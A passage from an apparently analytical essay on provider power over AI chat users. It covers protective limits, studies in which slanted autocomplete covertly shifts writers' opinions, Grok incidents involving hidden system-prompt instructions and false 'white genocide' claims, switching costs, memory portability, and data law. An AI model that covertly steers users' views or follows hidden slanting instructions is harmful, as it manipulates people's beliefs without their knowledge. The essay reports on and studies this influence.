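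Bye and Kuhlmann presume that people are competent to report their own experience. In their view, an institution that wants to override someone's account must show adequate grounds, do so openly, and remain willing to be corrected. The ability to change the software is not adequate grounds. They also point out that an institution can err by leaving a harmful attachment alone or by breaking up a useful conversation, and they think institutions count only the first as a mistake.

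They expect the second mistake to harm neurodivergent people most, such as some autistic users who find it easier to talk with a model because they needn't read faces or hide their own habits. They write that some isolated people would otherwise talk to no one. They also describe a loop in which users who fear being judged stop mentioning these conversations, and institutions then take the lack of reports as evidence that hardly anyone benefits.

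Some of the limits they criticize can be explained more simply by cost. As they note, a model reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. If each exchange adds the same amount of text, one conversation of 100 exchanges requires processing 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 units of text, while ten conversations of ten exchanges require 550. Providers can save intermediate results to reduce the processing, but these soon expire. A cap on long conversations may therefore imply nothing about the user's judgment. It can still harm someone who has spent weeks developing an idea in one conversation, and she could reasonably ask to pay for more.

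Limits meant to protect the user are harder to assess. The main reply to Bye and Kuhlmann is that a provider has a duty of care. It knows that some users are children or in crisis, but it can't examine each of them, and if it waits for proof that a particular user has been harmed, it may act too late. A person's own account can also mislead. In Zhu and colleagues' surveys, people reported as much immediate benefit from the kind of use linked to weaker judgment as from the other kind. Someone in a manic episode may also feel better than ever.

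Bye and Kuhlmann accept much of this. They describe the harms as severe and a duty of care as "ethically and legally non-negotiable", and they don't ask providers to support every kind of conversation equally. They object to a blanket presumption. In medicine, they point out, doctors prescribing drugs that can cause dependence screen individual patients and don't assume that every patient is compromised. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a doctor can examine a patient, while a chat service mostly has the user's messages to go on. Closer screening would also mean closer monitoring of what users write.

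The duty of care seems to justify some limits much better than others. It supports stepping in when a user describes a plan to kill herself, with or without her consent. It gives less support to interrupting an adult with a reminder when she has spent a month working on a book in the same conversation and shown no sign of distress. A provider could explain why a reminder appeared, let adults turn reminders off when there are no warning signs, and publish what it knows about whom reminders help and whom they drive away. Some reminders might be justified even for the person writing the book, but she could then examine and dispute the reasons for them.

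## How a model's suggestions change users' opinions

By shaping a model's suggestions, a provider may change what users believe as well as what they write. A user may not notice this influence when the model finishes her sentence with an opinion she hadn't quite formed, though she can see when it refuses a request or reminds her to take a break.

### Informing, persuading, steering and manipulating

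Suppose the caseworker is writing to a landlord in a program that suggests her next few words. The program could influence her in several ways:

- It informs her if it shows that the tenant has ten days left to request a hearing, which she can check.
- It persuades her if she asks whether to settle and it openly argues that she should.
- It steers her by default if she types "We propose" and it offers "a settlement" simply because letters in the training data often continued that way. She gets no argument, but one choice is now easier than the others.
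- It manipulates her if landlords have secretly paid the provider to push settlements, and the suggestions exaggerate the risks of a hearing.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes one worry about manipulation as the loss of people's autonomy through deception or influence that bypasses their reasoning. Steering by default can also bypass reasoning, so the boundary between it and manipulation isn't sharp. The difference seems to depend largely on intent, but a provider that discovers an accidental slant and keeps quiet about it has moved much closer to manipulation. The caseworker can't tell which she is facing, because the suggestion "a settlement" looks the same on her screen whether it comes from old letters or a landlord paid for it.

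### Autocomplete with a hidden slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made it argue for one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those whose assistant criticized it.

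Some of the same researchers then tried more political subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote an essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favor testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

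On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. That average difference could mean that about half of the people with the assistant moved a full point.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions, then weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't shift.

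Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking.

The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. The rest may be because the suggestions arrived one at a time and fitted each writer's sentence, whereas people could skim the list. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words, which would mean that seeing the suggestions was enough. But those people had chosen to ignore the assistant, so they may already have differed from the control group.

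### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, some people learned of the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

Warnings did reduce a model's influence in another study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. The published version reports a sample of 2,144 people. Those who read no warning moved 1.20 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who first read that the model's training data favored the opposing party moved 0.93 points, and those who also saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party moved 0.86. The stronger warning therefore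 reduced the effect by 28%, but it did so by making people less receptive to arguments that most economists would accept.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with an AI's help. A message about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

One possible reason for the difference is that people in those experiments were judging someone else's claim and could discount it. An essay writer who has accepted a suggestion would have to discount something she has just written. The warning about ChatGPT also told people which way to correct. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work only if it appeared beside each suggestion.

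### Judging sentences instead of thinking of them

The autocomplete experiments weren't designed to show why opinions shift. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at the writing process itself. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session on screen and asked what the writer had been thinking. They found a pattern that they call reactive writing:

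1. A suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and she reads it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said.
2. She decides whether she agrees with it, because that takes less effort than coming up with something herself. She has stopped asking what she thinks about the subject and started asking whether she can accept this sentence.
3. If she accepts it, she rewords it and adds examples from her own life. If she rejects it, she may still spend her next sentence arguing against it.

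Most writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but "was fine with it". The writers controlled each sentence but not which ideas the assistant suggested, and nothing showed them when it had left out a good one.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media, so this part of their evidence isn't independent of that experiment's result. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, that would raise the share to about 50%. When only the words people wrote themselves were counted, the odds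 rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever a person had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the critical or favorable assistant at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.

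Bhat and colleagues compare this to Bernard Cohen's observation that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. If the assistant kept suggesting sentences about unpaid rent, the caseworker might write a thoughtful letter in her own words but never mention the broken heating.

### What readers think the writer believes

An assistant can also change what other people think a writer believes, even if her own opinion stays the same. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,939 writers in Britain. The assistants were Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and unlike in the autocomplete experiments, they were not instructed to favor a side.

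In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals. They rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then produced its own paragraph from one of these, and the writer edited it until it reflected her opinion. More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated both versions.

Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers thought writers of AI-assisted paragraphs held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points), better educated and less angry. They also found these paragraphs much more informative. All three models tended to shift readers' impressions in the same directions.

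Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, but they measure them against the writer's own paragraph, which may not express her opinion perfectly either. Just over half of the people who preferred the model's version said it reflected their opinion better. Someone who feels strongly about hospital waiting lists but writes hesitantly might be glad of the help. However, most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, even though they approved paragraphs that did.

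The researchers tried several ways to reduce this effect. Disclaimers, including ones that named the unwelcome distortions, did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2 when the researchers instructed the model to preserve the writer's position, but the drop could have been due to chance.

Reranking, which left the writing models unchanged, worked better. The researchers trained two other models to predict how strongly readers would think a writer held her view. They then had the assistant produce several drafts and chose the one closest to the impression her own writing would have given. This cut the added extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident. A provider that trains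 its model on users' preferences would therefore have little commercial reason to use reranking.

When a writer accepts a model's distortion, it may also influence readers who never used the model. In a later experiment, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and about zero for the least distorted.

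### Biases that didn't carry over

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wambsganss and others in which students reviewed one another's work in German with help from an AI assistant. Neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias, so there was probably no bias to transfer to the students.

Hossain and colleagues therefore used an assistant that they knew to be biased. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional student, whose biography varied only in name and pronouns. They then measured the share of sentences in each plan that described independent or ambitious behavior. Among students whose assistant was told to follow gender stereotypes, this share was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 12 points among students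 who wrote alone and 3 points among those whose assistant was told to avoid stereotypes.

An assistant can apparently reduce a bias as well as spread one, but each group had only about twenty essays, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The "neutral" assistant also had careful instructions, so the result doesn't show how a model behaves with its ordinary settings. Hossain and colleagues mention another experiment, by Baumler and Daumé, where stories stayed stereotypical even when the assistant suggested words that went against the stereotype.

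A model may also change users' general outlook without changing their opinions on particular issues. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested one model programmed to treat certain acts as wrong whatever their results, and another programmed to judge acts by their results. Both changed users' moral leanings in the expected direction, but only the change produced by the first model was linked to different attitudes toward public policies.

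### Can providers shift opinions, and do they?

The experiments with slanted assistants are fairly good evidence that a provider could shift users' opinions, at least briefly. It could do so without retraining the model, since hidden text in the prompt was enough in 2023. Whether the shift would last is unknown. Nearly all of these experiments lasted one session and paid participants to write on assigned subjects. Daily use might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to ignore an assistant that keeps pushing the same view. The caseworker, who knows a lot about evictions, may be harder to persuade on that subject than someone who has never thought about it.

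It is harder to establish whether a provider has done this on purpose. The best-documented cases involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change but said an employee had made it without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction. The Decoder later wrote that Grok's answers to the same questions were still softer than before.

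For several hours in May 2025, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*). xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish its prompts from then on (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

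So people with access to xAI's system prompt have deliberately favored a view at least once, and probably twice. Whether one thinks the company itself intended this depends on how far one believes its account. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) takes the less charitable view, citing the discovery in July that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. That is weaker evidence of intent than a written instruction, because a model that has learned who owns the company might do it without being told. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk, for instance on immigration.

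Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a newer study, in which Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked Grok and a GPT model for voting advice on nearly 500 American elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while GPT leaned the other way. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of its lean seems to have come from the sources it found. The researchers also found extra instructions that users couldn't see in some of Grok's requests. These could help explain the lean, but their presence doesn't show that anyone wrote them to help a party.

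None of these reports on Grok measured whether users changed their minds. They are also probably a misleading guide to what a deliberate slant would look like, because people noticed the 2025 cases when someone could read the prompt or the answers became absurd. If a model began recommending settling 5% more often than before, there would be no readable prompt or absurd answer to reveal the change.

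Evidence about unintended influence is stronger. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss either policy proposals or travel with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They didn't tell the models to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the average opinion moved on many proposals. The effect was smaller than in studies where models were told to persuade, and the researchers found no significant overall difference among the six models.

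But some of this influence may have been good for people. Hewitt and colleagues compared the shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a model as after deliberating, though only deliberation was followed by supporters of different parties moving closer together. The researchers caution that similar results needn't come from similar reasoning. Even so, the similarity is a good reason not to treat every change of opinion as a harm.

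### What makes a model different from an editor

Anyone who helps someone write or think will influence them. An editor cuts paragraphs he finds dull, a teacher chooses which historians to assign, and a search engine ranks one page above another. An AI assistant can't avoid this either, because it has to suggest some word next. If influencing people through default choices were wrong in itself, most education would be wrong too.

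The reply is right that influence can't be the complaint, but separate editors, like the doctors in a city, lean in different directions. Suppose 10,000 editors each lean to one side by a random amount, typically 10 points. If their leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average lean across all their writers is typically 10/√10,000, or 0.1 points. If the same writers all use one assistant that leans by 10 points, the average lean is 10. Real editors' leanings cancel out less well because they aren't independent, since many editors went to similar schools and read the same newspapers. Having several AI providers doesn't guarantee much canceling either, as the three writing models in Britain tended to distort impressions in the same directions.

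Search engines had this kind of reach long before chatbots did, but an assistant's suggestions appear inside a person's own sentence and go out under her name. An editor may also add a claim to her article, but she can usually see the change and ask him about it.

There is some evidence that people respond differently to AI than to one another. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but an AI trained on slightly biased human answers called 65% of them sad. Among people who saw the AI's answers, the share of groups they called sad before seeing its answer gradually rose from about 50% to 61%. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such increase. Much of this difference may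 be because those humans were less biased than the AI, calling about 55% of the groups sad. But people also picked up less of the AI's bias when the researchers told them it was a person, so how people regard AI seems to have mattered too. Judging faces is very different from judging a policy, however. People's judgments also improved when the AI was accurate.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, and some evidence supports this habit. In the essay experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues, outlining a position first seemed to protect people's later reasoning. In the British study, the average distortion was about 10 points when the model worked from a rating or a list of reasons, and 5 to 6 when it revised a finished paragraph. Writing first therefore seems to remove about half of the distortion. To remove more, a writer has to check the revised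 version for claims stronger than her own.

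## Stored conversations and the cost of leaving

A writer who gets tired of correcting a model's slant can move to another provider. The time, money, data and habits she loses by moving are her switching cost. If these losses keep her with a provider she would otherwise leave, she is locked in.

### What a long-term user can take along

Suppose the caseworker has used a personal ChatGPT account for two years. If she leaves, she can easily take some of what she has built up, but other parts can't be moved at all.

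| What she has built up | Can she export it? | Can another service use it? | Portable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Yes | Yes, fully in some services and as a reference file in others | ZIP archive |
| The provider's memory of her | Partly, by asking the model to write it out | Yes, with some loss | Plain text |
| Custom instructions | Yes, by copying them | Yes, though another model may follow them differently | Plain text |
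| Connected files | They never left their original place | Yes, once she grants access | The files themselves |
| Habits fitted to one model | Only those she can describe | Hardly | None |
| Skills she no longer practices | No | No | None |

Conversations are the simplest part to move. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user can request an archive from the settings menu. It may take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Gemini accepts such archives up to 5 gigabytes and lets users continue the old chats, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) reports in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* that Meta also imports chat files, while Claude takes a summary of the old service's memory instead.

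She would lose more by moving to a second ChatGPT account than to Gemini. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* tells users to upload the exported file to a new chat, where the model can consult it. The old conversations don't reappear as separate chats, and memories and custom instructions don't transfer.

Memory is harder to move. Google and Anthropic both give new users a prompt to paste into their old service, requesting a list of what it remembers about them. The user then pastes the reply into the new service. Anthropic's prompt, published in *Import and export your memory from Claude*, includes instructions to leave nothing out and to confirm whether the list is complete, but the old model's reply is the user's only evidence that it is. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, even the memory summary that users can open in their settings may omit details,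 and ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

More information can be lost when memories are imported into the new service. Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude, which focuses on work topics, may not keep unrelated personal details. Claude would probably keep the caseworker's preferred letter style but might not keep a note about her children.

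Custom instructions are just text, up to 5,000 characters for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI announced in September that it plans to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, and offer a way to convert them into plugins, another OpenAI product (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Files in Google Drive or Dropbox stay where they are, so a new service only needs permission to read them. But a file that a user uploads to a colleague's shared folder in ChatGPT belongs to the colleague, and the user loses it if the colleague removes them from the folder.

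Her habits will be of little use with another model, even if she writes them down, because it will make different mistakes. Losing skills makes it harder for her to give up AI, but not to change providers. If she can no longer write a good letter alone, she can still switch, because the new model can write letters too.

### Whether one model can use another's notes

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tests what happens when a model inherits notes that another model wrote. Goyal and Ray created 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could get them only from the history. Two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, each condensed the histories into notes, then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's.

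When Qwen and Llama used each other's notes, one model's accuracy changed by about 10 percentage points and the other's by about 13 points in the opposite direction. This may be because Qwen's notes kept more of the evidence needed to answer the questions, about 86% compared with about 65% for Llama's in an early check, so both models probably did better with Qwen's notes. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, such as project, deadline and date, swapping notes made almost no difference to accuracy.

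About 80% of the notes' shortfall came from information the writer had left out. Goyal and Ray then tried to repair inherited notes by rewriting them. Without the original history, the rewritten notes never brought the new model up to 90% of its performance with its own notes. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

The models were much weaker than those behind current chat apps, which presumably write fuller notes, so the exact figures won't carry over. But the caseworker should probably still take her full conversations with her as well as the summary, because no model can recover a tenant's hearing date from notes that don't mention it.

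### How much worse a service can get before users leave

Let g be what a user would gain each month from a better service, m the number of months she expects to use it, and S her switching cost. If she thinks only about money and convenience, she leaves when

g × m > S.

If her provider's service starts out as good as its rival's, the provider can make its service worse by up to S/m a month before she leaves.

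Suppose moving would take the caseworker eight hours, mostly to test the new model on old cases, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Her switching cost is then $240. (All numbers here are illustrative.) If she expects to use the new service for a year, her current provider can make her up to $20 a month worse off without losing her. It could raise its monthly price from $20 to almost $40, or let the quality of its letters decline until she spends nearly 40 more minutes a month correcting them.

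An import tool that cut the move to two hours would lower her switching cost to $60 and the provider's margin to $5 a month. If models were changing so fast that she expected to move again in three months, the margin would rise to $80 a month on the original figures, because she would have less time to recover the cost. So rapid progress doesn't necessarily weaken lock-in, though it may also let rivals offer larger advantages.

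Michael, a music listener invented for *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026), faces a similar calculation. He could save €3 a month by moving to a startup. He can download his listening history, but the startup can't turn it into the taste profile his current service built. If he expects to stay with the startup for a year, moving is worthwhile only if the time he would spend rebuilding the profile is worth less than €36 to him.

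The formula assumes that the caseworker notices the decline, but she may not notice if a hosted model changes silently. It also leaves out new customers, who lose nothing by choosing a rival, so a provider that wants to grow can't safely make its service worse for everyone. The provider could offer newcomers a discount, as phone companies often do. Since it can see how much history each user has stored, it could also favor the users who would find it easiest to leave, though this is not a documented practice.

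### Memory as a reason to stay

A chat service may become more useful as it learns more about someone, whereas a phone company's calls don't improve the longer a customer stays. Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that a chat service's usefulness grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, and that this makes AI memory the strongest form of lock-in yet created.

The paper doesn't test this and leaves measuring switching costs to future research. It seems at least as likely that the benefit levels off. Once a model has the information that the caseworker writes for tenants in plain English and never threatens a landlord, it has much of what it needs. The details of last year's closed cases are useless or even misleading.

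Personal conversations may be different. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving a service becomes psychologically as well as practically difficult when it has stored someone's confidences and relationship troubles. It predicts that letting people move their data to another service would weaken this effect. That is plausible for facts, but an archive does not include the model, and the protester who lost GPT-4o said that Rui wasn't Rui without it.

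*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes the work of switching providers from the context a user can't take along. AI agents can increasingly do that work, so if the caseworker's eight hours were all copying and testing, agents would save her most of that time. Lasting lock-in would then come from context she can't export, such as a record of past interactions that a provider uses to train a better model.

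### Evidence that many people could leave

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users. Four in five had tried a second AI assistant, and about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 7% of people overall but had a one-third share for coding.

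Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited people through an online panel and weighted their answers to match American AI users. The results are strong evidence that most people know how to use a rival, but weaker evidence that people can stop using a particular provider for a particular task. The caseworker might ask Gemini for recipes every evening and still depend on ChatGPT for her letters.

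People may stay with one assistant without being locked in. Those whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks among services (38%), yet they gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice. Many may be satisfied, or not care enough to look for alternatives.

Prompts are plain text, so a request that works in one chat app usually works in another. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* finds that switching requires little learning and that saved context is the main difficulty. For a question about a rash or a draft of an ordinary email, several models are similar enough that the user could use a different one every day.

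Competition gives some providers a reason to help new users bring their saved context with them. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises to import what matters "in under a minute". Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, likewise presented the import tools Google launched in March 2026 as a way to avoid starting over. A company with fewer users has more to gain from easy switching than the market leader does, but people can move in either direction. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a guide from Taiwan, covers moving memories and chats both ways between Claude and ChatGPT.

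These tools depend on the old provider still offering exports, and on its model answering the prompt. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress "inconsistent and very incomplete". The organization, which promotes moving personal data between services, notes that agents make this harder because they can scatter that data among memory, tools, files and permissions. So lock-in is probably weak for casual users and stronger for people whose work runs through one provider's agents, though nobody seems to have measured how much either group would lose by leaving.

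### Who else can read the record

Importing a conversation doesn't remove it from the old service. Unless the caseworker deletes the original, two companies now have her tenants' stories. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that runs on the user's own device and flags exported conversations that may be sensitive, so the user can leave them out. It relies on simple keywords and patterns, so it will presumably miss some.

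Deleting the original takes several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that the service saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Zou's experiment, users chose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than for any other privacy feature tested, though they might pay less if the money were real.

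If the charity provides the account, the caseworker has less control over the record than a private user does. With a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account, she can't export her chats through the settings. At a university, administrators decide whether users can export theirs, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*. Google's import tools don't accept work accounts. If she changes jobs, she may have to leave two years of context with her old employer, which may also be able to read it. ChatGPT Enterprise lets administrators connect compliance software that collects employees' conversations. American employers can generally monitor accounts that they provide, while European employers need a legal basis under data protection law.

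There are good reasons for some of this, since the conversations contain tenants' confidential information and the charity may have to show a regulator how it handled a case. But when an employee uses a work account to ask the model whether she should look for another job, her question also goes to her employer's system.

Courts can override a user's choice to delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, in copyright suits brought by The New York Times and others. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, even though those users were not involved in the dispute, but it exempted Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI no longer had to save new data after that September. Wang later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and District Judge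 Sidney Stein upheld this in January 2026.

Removing names gives limited protection when people describe their own lives in detail. But the plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence of how ChatGPT uses their articles and had no interest in particular users. A user faces a more direct risk as a party to a case. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude about his legal position. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what he typed, and his lawyers hadn't directed him to use Claude.

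A federal court in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material, because the law protects a party's own preparation for a case. The facts of the two cases differ, so they don't settle whether a landlord's lawyer could demand the caseworker's chats. But the caseworker would be unwise to assume that a chat about the weak points of a tenant's case is as private as a conversation with the tenant's lawyer.

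Exporting the record also creates a copy that someone else can find. Agents took Heppner's documents from devices they had seized, not from Anthropic. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that in a conflict zone, an archive on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint.

### What portability law covers

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to receive personal data that they have "provided" to a company. The data must come in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, based on their consent or a contract with them. They can also ask the company to send the data directly to another service where technically feasible.

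European regulators' guidelines interpret "provided" to include data that a company observes as someone uses its service, such as a search history, but not what it infers from that data, such as a credit score. Applied to a chat service, this produces some odd divisions:

- The caseworker's messages and custom instructions are covered.
- A saved note that a tenant's hearing is on March 12 probably is too, if it only repeats what she typed and concerns her own data closely enough to count.
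- A note that she avoids confrontation, which the service worked out from her letters, probably isn't.
- The model's answers are uncertain, since the provider's software wrote them in response to what she provided.

She can still ask to see the inferred notes under Article 15, which gives people access to personal data about them whatever its origin. But Article 15 doesn't include the same right to a reusable format or a direct transfer. The inferences are also the part of memory a rival would find hardest to reproduce, so the law gives her the least help in moving the data most likely to keep her from leaving.

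Article 20 doesn't oblige a new service to accept the data, either. When Google launched its import tools, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where people have a legal right to take their data elsewhere. Direct transfer between services is rare. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical feasibility can still be the obstacle. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (2026), Borem and Dusseault blame tools that are hard to use, services that don't work together, and a lack of trust between those services.

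The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. Providers must let customers switch to another provider with no more than two months' notice, and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for switching. Customers can take the data they put into the service and the data generated by their use of it, but not the provider's trade secrets.

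That wording could include some inferred notes that the GDPR's portability right leaves out, although a provider might argue that a user's profile reveals how its system works. It is also unclear how far the Act covers chat apps. It covers software that customers use over a network, but its definition requires access to shared, scalable computing resources and doesn't mention chatbots. A company that rents a hosted model along with cloud storage has a much stronger claim under the Act than someone with a free chat account.

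Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that portability law still serves companies' interests more than individuals'. The principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* would extend portability beyond Article 20 to any personal data a service uses to customize its behavior, but not to the model's weights. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, suggest keeping a user's conversations and summaries in a separate hub that different AI apps could read and update. The three would consider penalties for locking in a user's context if providers refused to cooperate. With such a hub, the caseworker could change models without moving her conversations and summaries, but she would have to trust whoever ran it.

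## Running a model on one's own hardware

The caseworker wouldn't have to trust anyone with her conversations if she ran an open-weight model on a computer in her office. Before ChatGPT existed, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, argued in *Who does that server really serve?* against using companies' servers for work that a program on one's own computer could do.

### Stallman's argument against services

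The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some computing is a person's own, because she could in principle do it by running a program on her own computer. Stallman's clearest example is translating a text.
2. If she uses a company's server instead, the company decides which program runs, and she has to send it her data.
3. The company can therefore watch her work and "silently impose changes" on it, as if she had installed a program with spyware and a back door.

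He concludes that nobody should use such a service. Drafting a letter from one's own notes seems as clear a case as translation. He doesn't count web search as one, because the searcher didn't supply the collection being searched.

Stallman counts a rented server as the user's own if the user controls the software on it. He points out that publishing a server's software gives freedom to the company that runs the server, but not to the people who use it. The same applies when a company sells access to an open-weight model it hosts, though its customers can look for the model elsewhere if the company drops it.

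The argument is weakest where no adequate free program exists. Stallman advises doing without, and giving time or money to help develop one. If the caseworker did without, nine tenants a day who had no part in her decision would get no letter. Stallman accurately describes what she gives up by using a service, but he doesn't show that this loss always outweighs what she and the tenants gain.

### The five powers under five arrangements

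The table shows who holds each of the provider's five powers under different arrangements. The "trainer" is the company that trained the model. A fully open model has public weights, training data and code.

| Power | Chat app | API, pinned version | Open-weight model, rented server | Open-weight model, at home | Fully open model, at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | provider | provider, which promises not to | user | user | user |
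| Withdraw it | provider | provider, usually with notice | server's owner, but user can move her copy | nobody | nobody |
| Restrict topics | provider | provider and developer | trainer, unless user retrains it | trainer, unless user retrains it | trainer, but outsiders can trace the cause |
| Shape suggestions | provider | provider and developer | trainer | trainer | trainer, but outsiders can trace the cause |
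| Keep the record | provider | provider and developer | user, on the owner's disks | user | user |

Local model weights are stored in a file that stays the same until the user replaces it, which makes other people's tests more useful to her. If a university finds that a model misquotes eviction law, and her file has the same hash as the one tested, the finding applies to her copy.

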